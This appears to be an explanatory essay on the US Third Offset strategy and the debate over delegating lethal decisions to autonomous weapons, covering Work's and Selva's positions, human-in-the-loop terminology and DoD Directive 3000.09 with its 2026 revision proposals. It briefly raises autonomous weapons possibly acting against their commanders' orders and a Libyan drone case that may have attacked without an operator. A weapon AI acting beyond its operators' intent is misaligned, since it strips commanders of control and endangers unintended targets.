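# How Much Decision Authority Militaries Should Give Machines: The Question the Third Offset Left Open

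## The Third Offset and the decision it left open

The Third Offset was a United States defence strategy that ran from 2014 to about 2018. It aimed to restore a military lead over China and Russia, chiefly through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Its main advocate was Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. The strategy depended on delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make, within limits that people set beforehand. Work and the senior officers who backed him accepted that machines had to make some military decisions. They did not settle how many, whether the decision to use force could ever be one of them, or what the United States should do if a rival delegated more to its machines.

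### Two Cold War precedents

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength without copying it. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in spring 2016, Work said the United States would never try to match a rival "tank for tank, plane for plane, person for person". It would look for an advantage that made the rival's numbers matter less. Work counted two earlier offset strategies, both from the Cold War.

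In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies could field against an invasion of Western Europe, according to the RAND Corporation study *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021). President Eisenhower thought that tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, so his administration relied on nuclear weapons instead, including small ones for use on the battlefield. This required engineers to shrink the bomb, and it raised the question of who could fire it. In a December 2015 speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work recalled a plan to give battalion commanders a nuclear munition the size of a football and the authority to release it, which he called "a scary thought" (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). The military had to decide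 how far down the chain of command to delegate the use of force well before anyone thought of delegating it to a computer.

The nuclear threat lost its credibility once the Soviet Union had a comparable arsenal, because carrying it out could have led to a general nuclear war. In 1973 the Pentagon began a research programme to find an alternative. Its planners could either make nuclear weapons more usable or build conventional weapons that hardly ever missed, and the government chose the second option. Soviet doctrine was to attack in successive waves until one broke through, so the Americans planned to find and destroy the later waves far behind the front. They needed guided bombs and missiles, sensors to find the targets, and communications to connect the sensors to the weapons. According to Work, the Soviet general staff had concluded by 1984 that it could no longer achieve its aims in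 a conventional war.

The RAND historians are rightly wary of this story. Nobody in the 1950s called the nuclear build-up an offset. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so it is hard to say whether either strategy would have worked. The United States did use its precision weapons to great effect against Iraq in 1991, but the Iraqi army was much weaker than the Soviet one. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who helped Work oversee the Third Offset, told the historians that the "myth" of the first two offsets was useful because it inspired people. The precedents explain why Work expected technology to restore the American position again, but they are weak evidence that it would.

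### The problem of 2014

By 2014, American planners believed the United States was losing the advantage it had gained in the 1970s. While it fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, China and Russia had acquired their own long-range precision weapons and the means to direct them.

Work called such an arrangement a battle network, and his example in Brussels was the British air defence of 1940. Radar and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Staff in underground command posts, connected by telephone, received the reports and decided where to send the fighters. The fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons carried out the defence. A modern battle network has the same parts, with satellites and guided missiles in place of lookouts and Spitfires.

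If both sides have one, an American force fighting in Asia or Europe must cross an ocean under missile fire as dense and accurate as its own, then fight an equally well-equipped enemy near that enemy's home territory. Throughout, the enemy will jam its signals and attack its computers. Work cited eastern Ukraine as an early example. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire fell on them within minutes of their using the radio.

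### Work's hypothesis and its five parts

Work's answer was to put AI into every part of the battle network. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes his prediction that advances in AI and autonomy will bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". After leaving office, he argued in a book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, that a network in which software sorts the sensor data, spots the pattern and drafts the plan will go from observation to action faster than one in which people do all of this. Even imperfect machines would improve the whole force's performance if their decisions came faster than a person's and were no worse.

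He acknowledged that this was a hypothesis. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had told him that AI was at a turning point but that the board could not prove this. The Pentagon therefore began by paying for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

Work divided the programme into five parts. He outlined them in November 2015, in a conversation recorded in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, and discussed them at more length in his speech the following month.

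Learning machines came first, and were meant to handle work that involves too much data or allows too little time for people. When an American aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy radar signal, the crew used to record it, fly home and wait for specialists to devise a countermeasure. A learning system on board would devise one during the same flight.

Under human-machine collaboration, the machine prepares information and a person decides. Work's example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which merges the readings of the aircraft's sensors into one picture in front of the pilot's eyes. (He also liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which amateurs with ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and machines.)

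Assisted human operations meant equipping individual soldiers with wearable electronics, head-up displays, and perhaps exoskeletons. Robert Work compared it to a car's lane-departure warning, which alerts the driver but leaves the driver to steer.

In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopter already did with the Gray Eagle drone. Uncrewed systems at the time often needed several operators each, but Work wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm.

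The last part was network-enabled weapons, which share information with one another and keep working under electronic attack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, to find its target without GPS.

Work's wording about this last part shows the difficulty about force. When he introduced these weapons in December 2015, he called them "semi-autonomous". A few minutes later, listing the five parts again, he called them "autonomous". Pentagon policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The change may have been a slip of the tongue, but he had also said "autonomous weapons" in November, and the distinction concerns the decision he had elsewhere promised to keep for people.

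He is more careful when he illustrates how the five parts would work together. Seven missiles fly at a group of enemy ships. One climbs above the rest, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new to the network. A learning machine analyses the report and suggests a change of tactics. The mission commander then decides on the change and has it loaded into the next seven missiles. Software does nearly everything, but a person still makes a decision between salvos. The example does not cover what should happen if the enemy has jammed the link to the commander, or if the second salvo cannot wait.

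### The rule on lethal authority

Work stated his rule most plainly at a *Washington Post* event in March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He made an exception only for things that move faster than human reaction time, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the matter.

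The rule is clear as a slogan but harder to reconcile with weapons that already existed. Work knew this, because he kept returning to missile defence. In December 2015 he had praised Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Its computer works out where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the spot is empty ground. He said the system "essentially takes over". In Brussels he imagined sixty missiles arriving at once, too many for any person to sort out. "The human will make the decision, but the machine protects," he said. Nobody decides on each shot in such a case, so the human decision is presumably the earlier one, to switch the system on and set the rules by which it fires.

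By the end of his time in office, Work was drawing the line on delegation in a different place. In Eliason (2017), *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, he grouped missile defence with cyber and electronic warfare as "primarily defensive" cases in which the Pentagon might delegate, but said people would always make decisions on offensive lethal action. This gave him two tests, whether a decision had to be made quickly and whether it was defensive. Both favour delegation when a volley of missiles is heading for a ship, but they conflict when an attacking weapon has two seconds to choose between a warship and a decoy, because speed favours delegation and the offensive purpose rules it out. Work did not say which test should take priority, and he did not regard the answer as permanent. He told Eliason that in thirty years people would "need to check in and see how this goes".

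At the *Post* event, he also worried that rivals might choose differently. Authoritarian governments might prefer weapons that act independently, he said, because such weapons would keep power in the hands of a few leaders. A regime that does not trust its sergeants and lieutenants to use their judgement, as a democracy does, has a reason to replace them with software. He had put forward the same idea in December 2015, explicitly as a hypothesis, noting that the Soviet Union had planned to automate its precision-strike network completely and that Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had recently predicted robotic units that could conduct operations independently. An old design and a general's forecast don't tell us much about what Chinese or Russian commanders would do with a working autonomous weapon, which might also act against their orders.

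The worry mattered more than it would have in the 1970s, because Work did not expect the technical lead to last. In 1975 the Americans judged, correctly, that the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced electronics. AI, by contrast, came from commercial companies and was available to everybody, and Work expected rivals to be "fast followers". When both sides can buy much the same technology, one of the few remaining differences is how much each side lets it decide. According to Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies*, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, publicly doubted that the United States could hold back without putting itself at a disadvantage.

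### Selva's conundrum

General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking American officer, said in January 2016 that building autonomous vehicles had become relatively simple. He made the remark in a discussion published as Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). He used the term "terminator conundrum" for the question of what to do when such a vehicle can kill and has an intelligence of its own. He asked how anyone would document that intelligence, understand it, or know for certain what it was going to do.

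The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, objected that a sea mine already does something similar, exploding when it detects a certain acoustic signal, with no person involved at that moment. Selva replied that such weapons are "robotic, but not intelligent". An engineer has written the signature into the code and testers have checked it, so the consequences are known. He distinguished these from a weapon that learns the signature for itself. He was prepared to let such a weapon learn and identify a target, but a human then had to decide whether to attack.

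Selva's line differs from Work's. His test was whether people can predict what a weapon will do, regardless of how fast events move or whether the weapon is attacking or defending. An old-fashioned mine passes that test even though no human approves each killing, while a learning system that defends a ship might fail it. The two most prominent advocates of the Third Offset both said that humans must decide on lethal force, but they would have disagreed about which weapons are acceptable.

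Selva did not think other countries would respect an American limit. "There will be violators," he said in August 2016, according to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions*, a report on Military.com. He still wanted rules, because without an agreed limit there is no baseline for detecting violations.

Selva's best-known statement came on 18 July 2017, before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Gary Peters asked him about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Peters described it as requiring a human operator in every lethal decision, which is stricter than its text. Selva predicted "a raucous debate" inside the Pentagon over whether to take humans out of that decision. He favoured keeping the restriction, because Americans "take our values to war" and because the law of war requires attacks to be proportionate and to discriminate between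 lawful and unlawful targets. He said it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life, but that the military should study such weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses. On cyber defence, he agreed entirely with Work. At the same hearing, he called it "an absolute requirement" that machines defend computer networks against other machines, since a defence at human speed would leave the enemy free to manoeuvre.

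### What became of the strategy

Work left the Pentagon in mid-2017, the committees he had set up wound down, and the name went out of use. Gentile and colleagues argue that the strategy ended largely because it had succeeded. The 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted its central ideas, above all that China and Russia were competitors against whom the military had to prepare. Their account relies heavily on interviews with the people involved, which they acknowledge, and they decline to judge whether the technology ever offset rivals' strengths. The new view of China and Russia did not resolve how much decision authority the military should give its weapons.

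The programme continued under other names. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over the work. The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). By comparison, Work estimated that the whole Third Offset added about $25 billion over three years.

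On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. (U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, has a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, which DefenseScoop reported on in the spring.) The military has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress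 does not act.

The emphasis has since shifted. Work wanted to avoid a contest of numbers. Hegseth told his audience that the military now needs "both quality and quantity", and the new command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces at scale and win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive things with inexpensive ones. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, does not cover what those machines may decide, but their number affects how many decisions a person can make for them. Someone piloting a single drone can approve each of its attacks, but someone in charge of several hundred, roughly the position of Work's swarm commander, has to leave most decisions to the software or leave most of the drones idle.

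### Three questions

What the Third Offset left open is easier to examine as three separate questions.

One open question is which decisions to delegate. An attack involves deciding where to look, what an object is, whether it is a lawful target, whether to fire, and when to stop. Selva would have let a machine identify the target and no more. Iron Dome's computer also determines which rockets to engage. "Lethal authority" could refer only to the decision to fire, or also to every decision that leads up to it.

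Another open question is under what conditions a machine should be allowed to decide. Work's tests were speed and self-defence, Selva's was predictability, and a weapon can pass one test and fail another. None of these tests covers a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, although the planners of 2014 expected the enemy to jam their communications.

The remaining question is who sets the limit on machines' authority. Work announced his rule at a newspaper's event, and a later deputy secretary could announce a different one. Selva thought that whether machines should ever decide to inflict harm needed a debate "nationally and internationally", which would involve Congress and other governments, including China's and Russia's.

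## What it means to give a machine a decision

Work cared most about which decision a machine made, and Selva about whether anyone could predict what it would do. The word "autonomy" covers both of these properties, as well as whether a person is watching. A proposal to give weapons more or less autonomy therefore means little unless it specifies which of the three should change.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides autonomy into three properties. Paul Scharre was a former infantryman at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Michael Horowitz was a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for policy on autonomous weapons. The first property is the task that a machine performs without human input, such as steering, identifying a target or setting off a warhead. The second is the control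 that a person keeps while the machine performs the task, which ranges from approving each action to having no way to intervene. The third is the complexity of the machine's processing, which ranges from a tripwire, through software that follows written rules, to systems that learn and whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading the code. Any one of these properties can change without the others changing.

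A simple device can have complete control of an attack while a sophisticated one has none. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) compares a mine with a toaster. Both use a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once someone has set them, but the mine is far more dangerous because of the task its switch performs. The targeting computer of a modern fighter aircraft is much more complex than either, yet it may only pass information to a pilot, who decides whether to attack.

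Putting better AI into a weapon does not by itself delegate the decision to attack. Improved image recognition might only help a missile hit the tank that a soldier chose. Delegation does not require AI either. Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the Pentagon's definitions never mention machine learning, because ordinary software is enough for some kinds of attack. His example was the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them without anyone's approval.

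The phrase "fully autonomous weapon" hides these differences. Scharre called "full autonomy" meaningless, since people set the mission and the limits of every military machine. In March 2026 Horowitz complained, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the AI company Anthropic had used the phrase in its dispute with the Pentagon although "nobody knows what they mean" by it. Experts can appear to disagree even about whether such weapons exist. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". They mean a drone that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. Allen means only a weapon that selects and attacks a target by itself, so both statements can be true. (Bondar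 and Mande also write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which contradicts their other statement unless they have changed the meaning in between.)

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, from finding a target to checking whether the attack worked. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate most of these steps with a fighter pilot attacking aircraft too far away to see.

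Before the flight, commanders decide where the pilot will patrol and what the pilot may attack. In the air, the radar detects other aircraft, and a computer tracks, identifies and displays them. The pilot has no picture of these aircraft, and selects the target by deciding which aircraft or group of aircraft to attack based on each one's height and speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the general situation.

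Then the pilot fires. Some missiles lock on to an aircraft before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever matches their settings. Because the pilot cannot call such a missile back, they have to control it beforehand by choosing the moment and direction of launch so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker switches on. After the missile detonates, someone judges the result and decides whether to attack again.

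A person can decide where to search, whether to accept an identification, what to attack, when to fire, whether to call the attack off and whether to repeat it. In this example, the computer does most of the identification and nobody can call the missile off, but the pilot still chooses the target. Other weapons divide the decisions differently. Operators can redirect the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, while other cruise missiles fly for hours towards a target that people may no longer be watching.

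The steps also affect one another. A pilot who chooses among aircraft that a computer has labelled hostile depends on those labels, so human selection gives people less control once a machine does the identification. Selva's preferred arrangement, in which the machine identifies the target and a human decides whether to attack, has this weakness.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human supervision in terms of a loop. Scharre gave the standard definitions in a UN talk published by CNAS (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to approve the next step. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but the person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene.

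The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. According to its glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" single targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one "can select and engage targets" by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

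"In the loop" can mean either that a machine pauses for human approval or that a person chose its target. People often treat the term as another name for semi-autonomous, "on the loop" for operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" for autonomous. These equivalences hold for many weapons, but under the first meaning they fail for the pilot's fire-and-forget missile. The Pentagon classes the missile as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, even though it doesn't pause for approval after launch. Scharre and Horowitz count it as "in the loop" because a human chose the specific target.

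The Pentagon classifies supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a missile defence system that an operator can shut off belongs to the same broad category as a drone that nobody can recall. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that an engagement can be too short for a supervising operator to prevent a wrong shot, although the operator can still prevent the next one.

Some weapons also fit more than one category, depending on their orders. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator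 in the loop.

The directive's wording does not fully resolve such a case, because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. The Altius arguably meets both definitions. For approval, the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of operating mode as autonomous. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. An autonomous capability that the maker built in but the military does not plan to use could therefore go without senior review, at least until the plan changes.

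Officials have added to the confusion. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. Allen replied that the colonel was wrong, and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. A Pentagon official repeated the mistake in June 2026, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a human in the loop, and it permits weapons that select their own targets if they pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption.

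### Six hard cases

In each of the following cases a person selects something. They differ in what the person selects and how long before the attack.

| Weapon | What a person selects | When | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | A stretch of water | When laying the mine, perhaps long before a ship comes | None, because the directive excludes mines |
| Homing torpedo | One ship | Just before launch | Semi-autonomous |
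| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | The kinds of object to shoot at | When setting the rules and switching to automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | A class of target and a search area | Before launch, sometimes hours before the attack | Autonomous |
| Drone that finishes an attack alone | One vehicle on a screen | Shortly before impact | Semi-autonomous |
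| Software that ranks targets for approval | One entry on the software's list | When approving the attack | Unsettled |

Whoever lays a mine does not know which ship will set it off. Scharre and Horowitz say debates about autonomous weapons usually leave mines out anyway, partly because mines are predictable, which was Selva's reason, and partly because they stay in a known place. The argument about place is weaker for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which releases a torpedo to chase a target when a ship passes. Scharre and Horowitz considered this weapon closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine, and reported that Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2. The directive excludes mines without distinguishing between the two kinds, so encapsulated torpedo mines would presumably fall outside the Pentagon's categories too.

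The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a propeller. It could not tell one ship from another, but the crew could, and they selected a specific ship to attack before firing because a torpedo fired at random would have been wasted.

The operator of a ship's close-in gun normally picks out incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. If there are too many, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer chooses the targets and fires, and an override switch stops it. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 countries had or were developing supervised defences of this general kind. In automatic mode nobody selects the individual missiles, but this has caused little controversy, probably because of where militaries use such systems. Sari (2026), in a University of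 Exeter working paper, observes that they have mostly fired at things like missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend automatic targeting to more kinds of target and to more crowded places, where it would matter much more that nobody selects the individual targets.

The Harpy and the American HARM missile both home in on radar signals, but the Harpy can fly for much longer. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Unless the crew launches it at a particular radar, it will probably run out of fuel before finding one. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours. (Allen puts its loitering time at up to nine hours.) Its operators can send it to search an area without knowing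 whether there is a radar there. Its long flight allows them to leave the choice of target to the machine, even if its seeker is no more advanced than the HARM's.

A drone that finishes its attack alone resembles the Wren with a camera. A pilot largely controlled early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, when automatic guidance could keep following the selected target even if the radio link failed. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is harder to classify. According to Tan, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could also identify and prioritise targets with its onboard vision. If an operator marks a row of parked bombers and the drone picks which one to attack, the Pentagon would still call this semi-autonomous.

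Software that ranks targets never fires, so formally a person always selects the target. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, yet it lists finding potential targets, presenting them to operators and prioritising them among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Whether it covers ranking software therefore depends on whether the software counts as part of a weapon. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) named targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as a possible cause of friendly fire, which suggests that he did not think the existing categories covered them. The operator decides late in the process and about a specific target, but the software has already determined the options, and an operator in a hurry may approve its first suggestion.

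### The word "select"

Sari notes that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the capacity to select and engage targets, and the disputes over these cases are largely about what selecting means. Someone who picks out one tank has selected a target, and so, in a looser sense, has someone who orders an attack on every tank of a certain model or on anything armoured in a certain valley. If all of these count as a person's selection, hardly any weapon is autonomous, since a person always chose at least a place. But if a seeker's lock on a signal counts as the machine's own selection, the Wren was autonomous, and autonomous weapons are more than 80 years old.

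Scharre and Horowitz rejected the idea that a homing weapon selects its own target, because accepting it would make the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". They instead defined an autonomous weapon as one meant to attack without any person having decided on "those specific targets". This definition is useful because it describes only what the person did or did not decide, so nobody has to settle whether a machine can make decisions the way a person does.

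The Pentagon's definition then depends on the word "specific". Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attacked it on this point, asking whether it is enough for an operator to select a target by type, location or behaviour. He worried that the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved. His objection is a good one, because a person can make a loose selection before the weapon has found anything. A weapon that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous could then search for something that fits the description.

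The 2023 directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and excludes a general class or a particular model of target. An order to attack any tank of one model would therefore make the weapon autonomous. But the definition does not limit how long before an attack the group may be selected or how far the weapon may search.

Tan shows why this matters with the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May it look for them one by one? If the tanks drive at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. After four and a half minutes, the flight time of the HARM, the circle would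 cover only about 16 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, and the number of other vehicles that the swarm might mistake for its targets grows at roughly the same rate. The order was equally specific in both cases, but after 20 minutes the swarm has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation.

Another clause of the directive offers some help. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise to stop or get more input from the operator. For the swarm, this works only if the commander has said what to do when the formation breaks up and the drones can detect the breakup. Getting input from the operator also requires a radio link that the enemy has not jammed.

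The choice of definition also helps one side in the debate over banning autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that critics define these weapons too broadly and then hold them to a stricter standard than the law of war contains. Scharre and Horowitz similarly warned that one campaign group's proposed standard for human control, if applied strictly, would ban weapons in use since the catapult. Gubrud had the opposite fear. He thought almost all advanced work in military robotics already fit the semi-autonomous category, so the Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

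### The proposals of 2026

These definitions became a practical question on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon had not published the new version by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that draws on the *Washington Post*. Meanwhile, outside experts argued about what the new version should contain.

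Bondar and Mande want to move the definition of an autonomous weapon system from the drone to the software that commands it. They argue that the Pentagon's test is already about function, since it depends on who selects and engages targets, but that people apply it to the object that flies and explodes. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and relies on a shared software system, Delta, to coordinate them. Bondar and Mande expect software of this kind to begin choosing targets and ordering strikes without an operator. They would therefore define such a system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs a whole force.

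People who inspect a weapon by itself can miss how its targets are selected. If a drone attacks only the target it receives over a network, someone who examined the drone alone would find nothing autonomous about its targeting, even if software sent the target and no person selected it.

The main problem with Bondar and Mande's proposal is its breadth. They add that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which goes much further than their own definition. A program that translates intercepted phone calls can lead to a kill, and so can one that schedules refuelling aircraft, though neither selects a target. Senior officials could not seriously review all such software. The reviews would either cause long delays or become a formality, and delays would defeat their other aim of getting this software into use faster.

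Their narrower definition avoids that problem, but it may not add much. Scharre and Horowitz already understood a weapon system to include the launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links, even when these are in different places. On that reading, the drone and the network in the example together already form an autonomous weapon system. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". A sentence in the directive confirming the broad reading would probably close most of the gap. Neither that sentence nor the narrower definition would cover software that ranks targets for a person to approve, because a person still intervenes.

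Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify them. He asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, with the scattered tanks as his test case. He also asks it to say which category "agentic warfare" belongs in, a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders.

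One objection is that Tan's update would still classify one weapon at a time, whereas Bondar and Mande's proposal at least deals with networks of connected platforms. Tan concedes that autonomy may in future lie mainly in such networks, which would strain definitions built around the individual weapon. If he is right, a more exact account of target groups would improve the part of the directive that is becoming less important.

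Clearer wording would also leave some disputes unresolved, because they are about facts. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out its precision strikes. Whether the drone acted autonomously depends on what, if anything, the operator chose before that particular flight, which outsiders cannot learn by inspecting the drone.

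For the scattered tanks, a limit in minutes and square kilometres would be more useful than a longer list of examples. But the same limit could not suit both an empty stretch of sea and a town. Tan recounts that the United States gave a similar reason in 2016 for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined: the right level changes with the weapon's surroundings.

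## The American limit and who may change it

Directive 3000.09 is the main written limit on what American weapons may decide. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current one in January 2023, when she held the same post. Congress never voted on it, and a later deputy secretary can replace it. During 2026, the White House ordered a rewrite, a Senate committee tried to write much of the policy into law, and an AI company tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit by contract.

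### What the directive requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Because the rule names commanders as well as operators, the person exercising the judgement may be an officer who planned the mission hours earlier. The rule also covers the use of force in general, not necessarily each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that someone has to assess the surroundings and decide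 to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. When the revised version came out, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an official who said that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Work's public promise never to delegate lethal authority probably helped to spread the common belief in a ban and the belief in a human-in-the-loop requirement, but the directive does not contain his position.

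The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing attacks on unintended targets to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That standard is reasonable, since a weapon could reach the lowest possible risk only by never attacking, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

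The directive does not cover some systems, including unarmed vehicles and everything in cyberspace. It therefore sets no limit on cyber defence, where Work and Selva both thought machines most clearly had to act at their own speed.

### Who signs, and who can skip the review

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which was Selva's post. Three must agree again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the one for research and engineering. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a military service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental.

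Four kinds of weapon can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does

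The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. So a ship's automatic gun can shoot down missiles without senior review, but a sentry gun that selects people as targets needs the review even if an operator watches it constantly.

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It still has to meet the standard on human judgement, pass the tests and undergo a legal review. Commanders also may not use or modify it for anything outside the exemption without approval. This narrows the gap in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a commander who wants to switch on an autonomous mode nobody had planned to use needs the three signatures.

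The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the officials who sign requests it. The waiver covers the approvals and their accompanying checks. As worded, it does not cover the standard itself, the testing rules or the general duty to review a weapon's legality, which appear elsewhere in the text. A weapon with a waiver must still leave room for human judgement, but no senior official has to verify that it does. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the provision.

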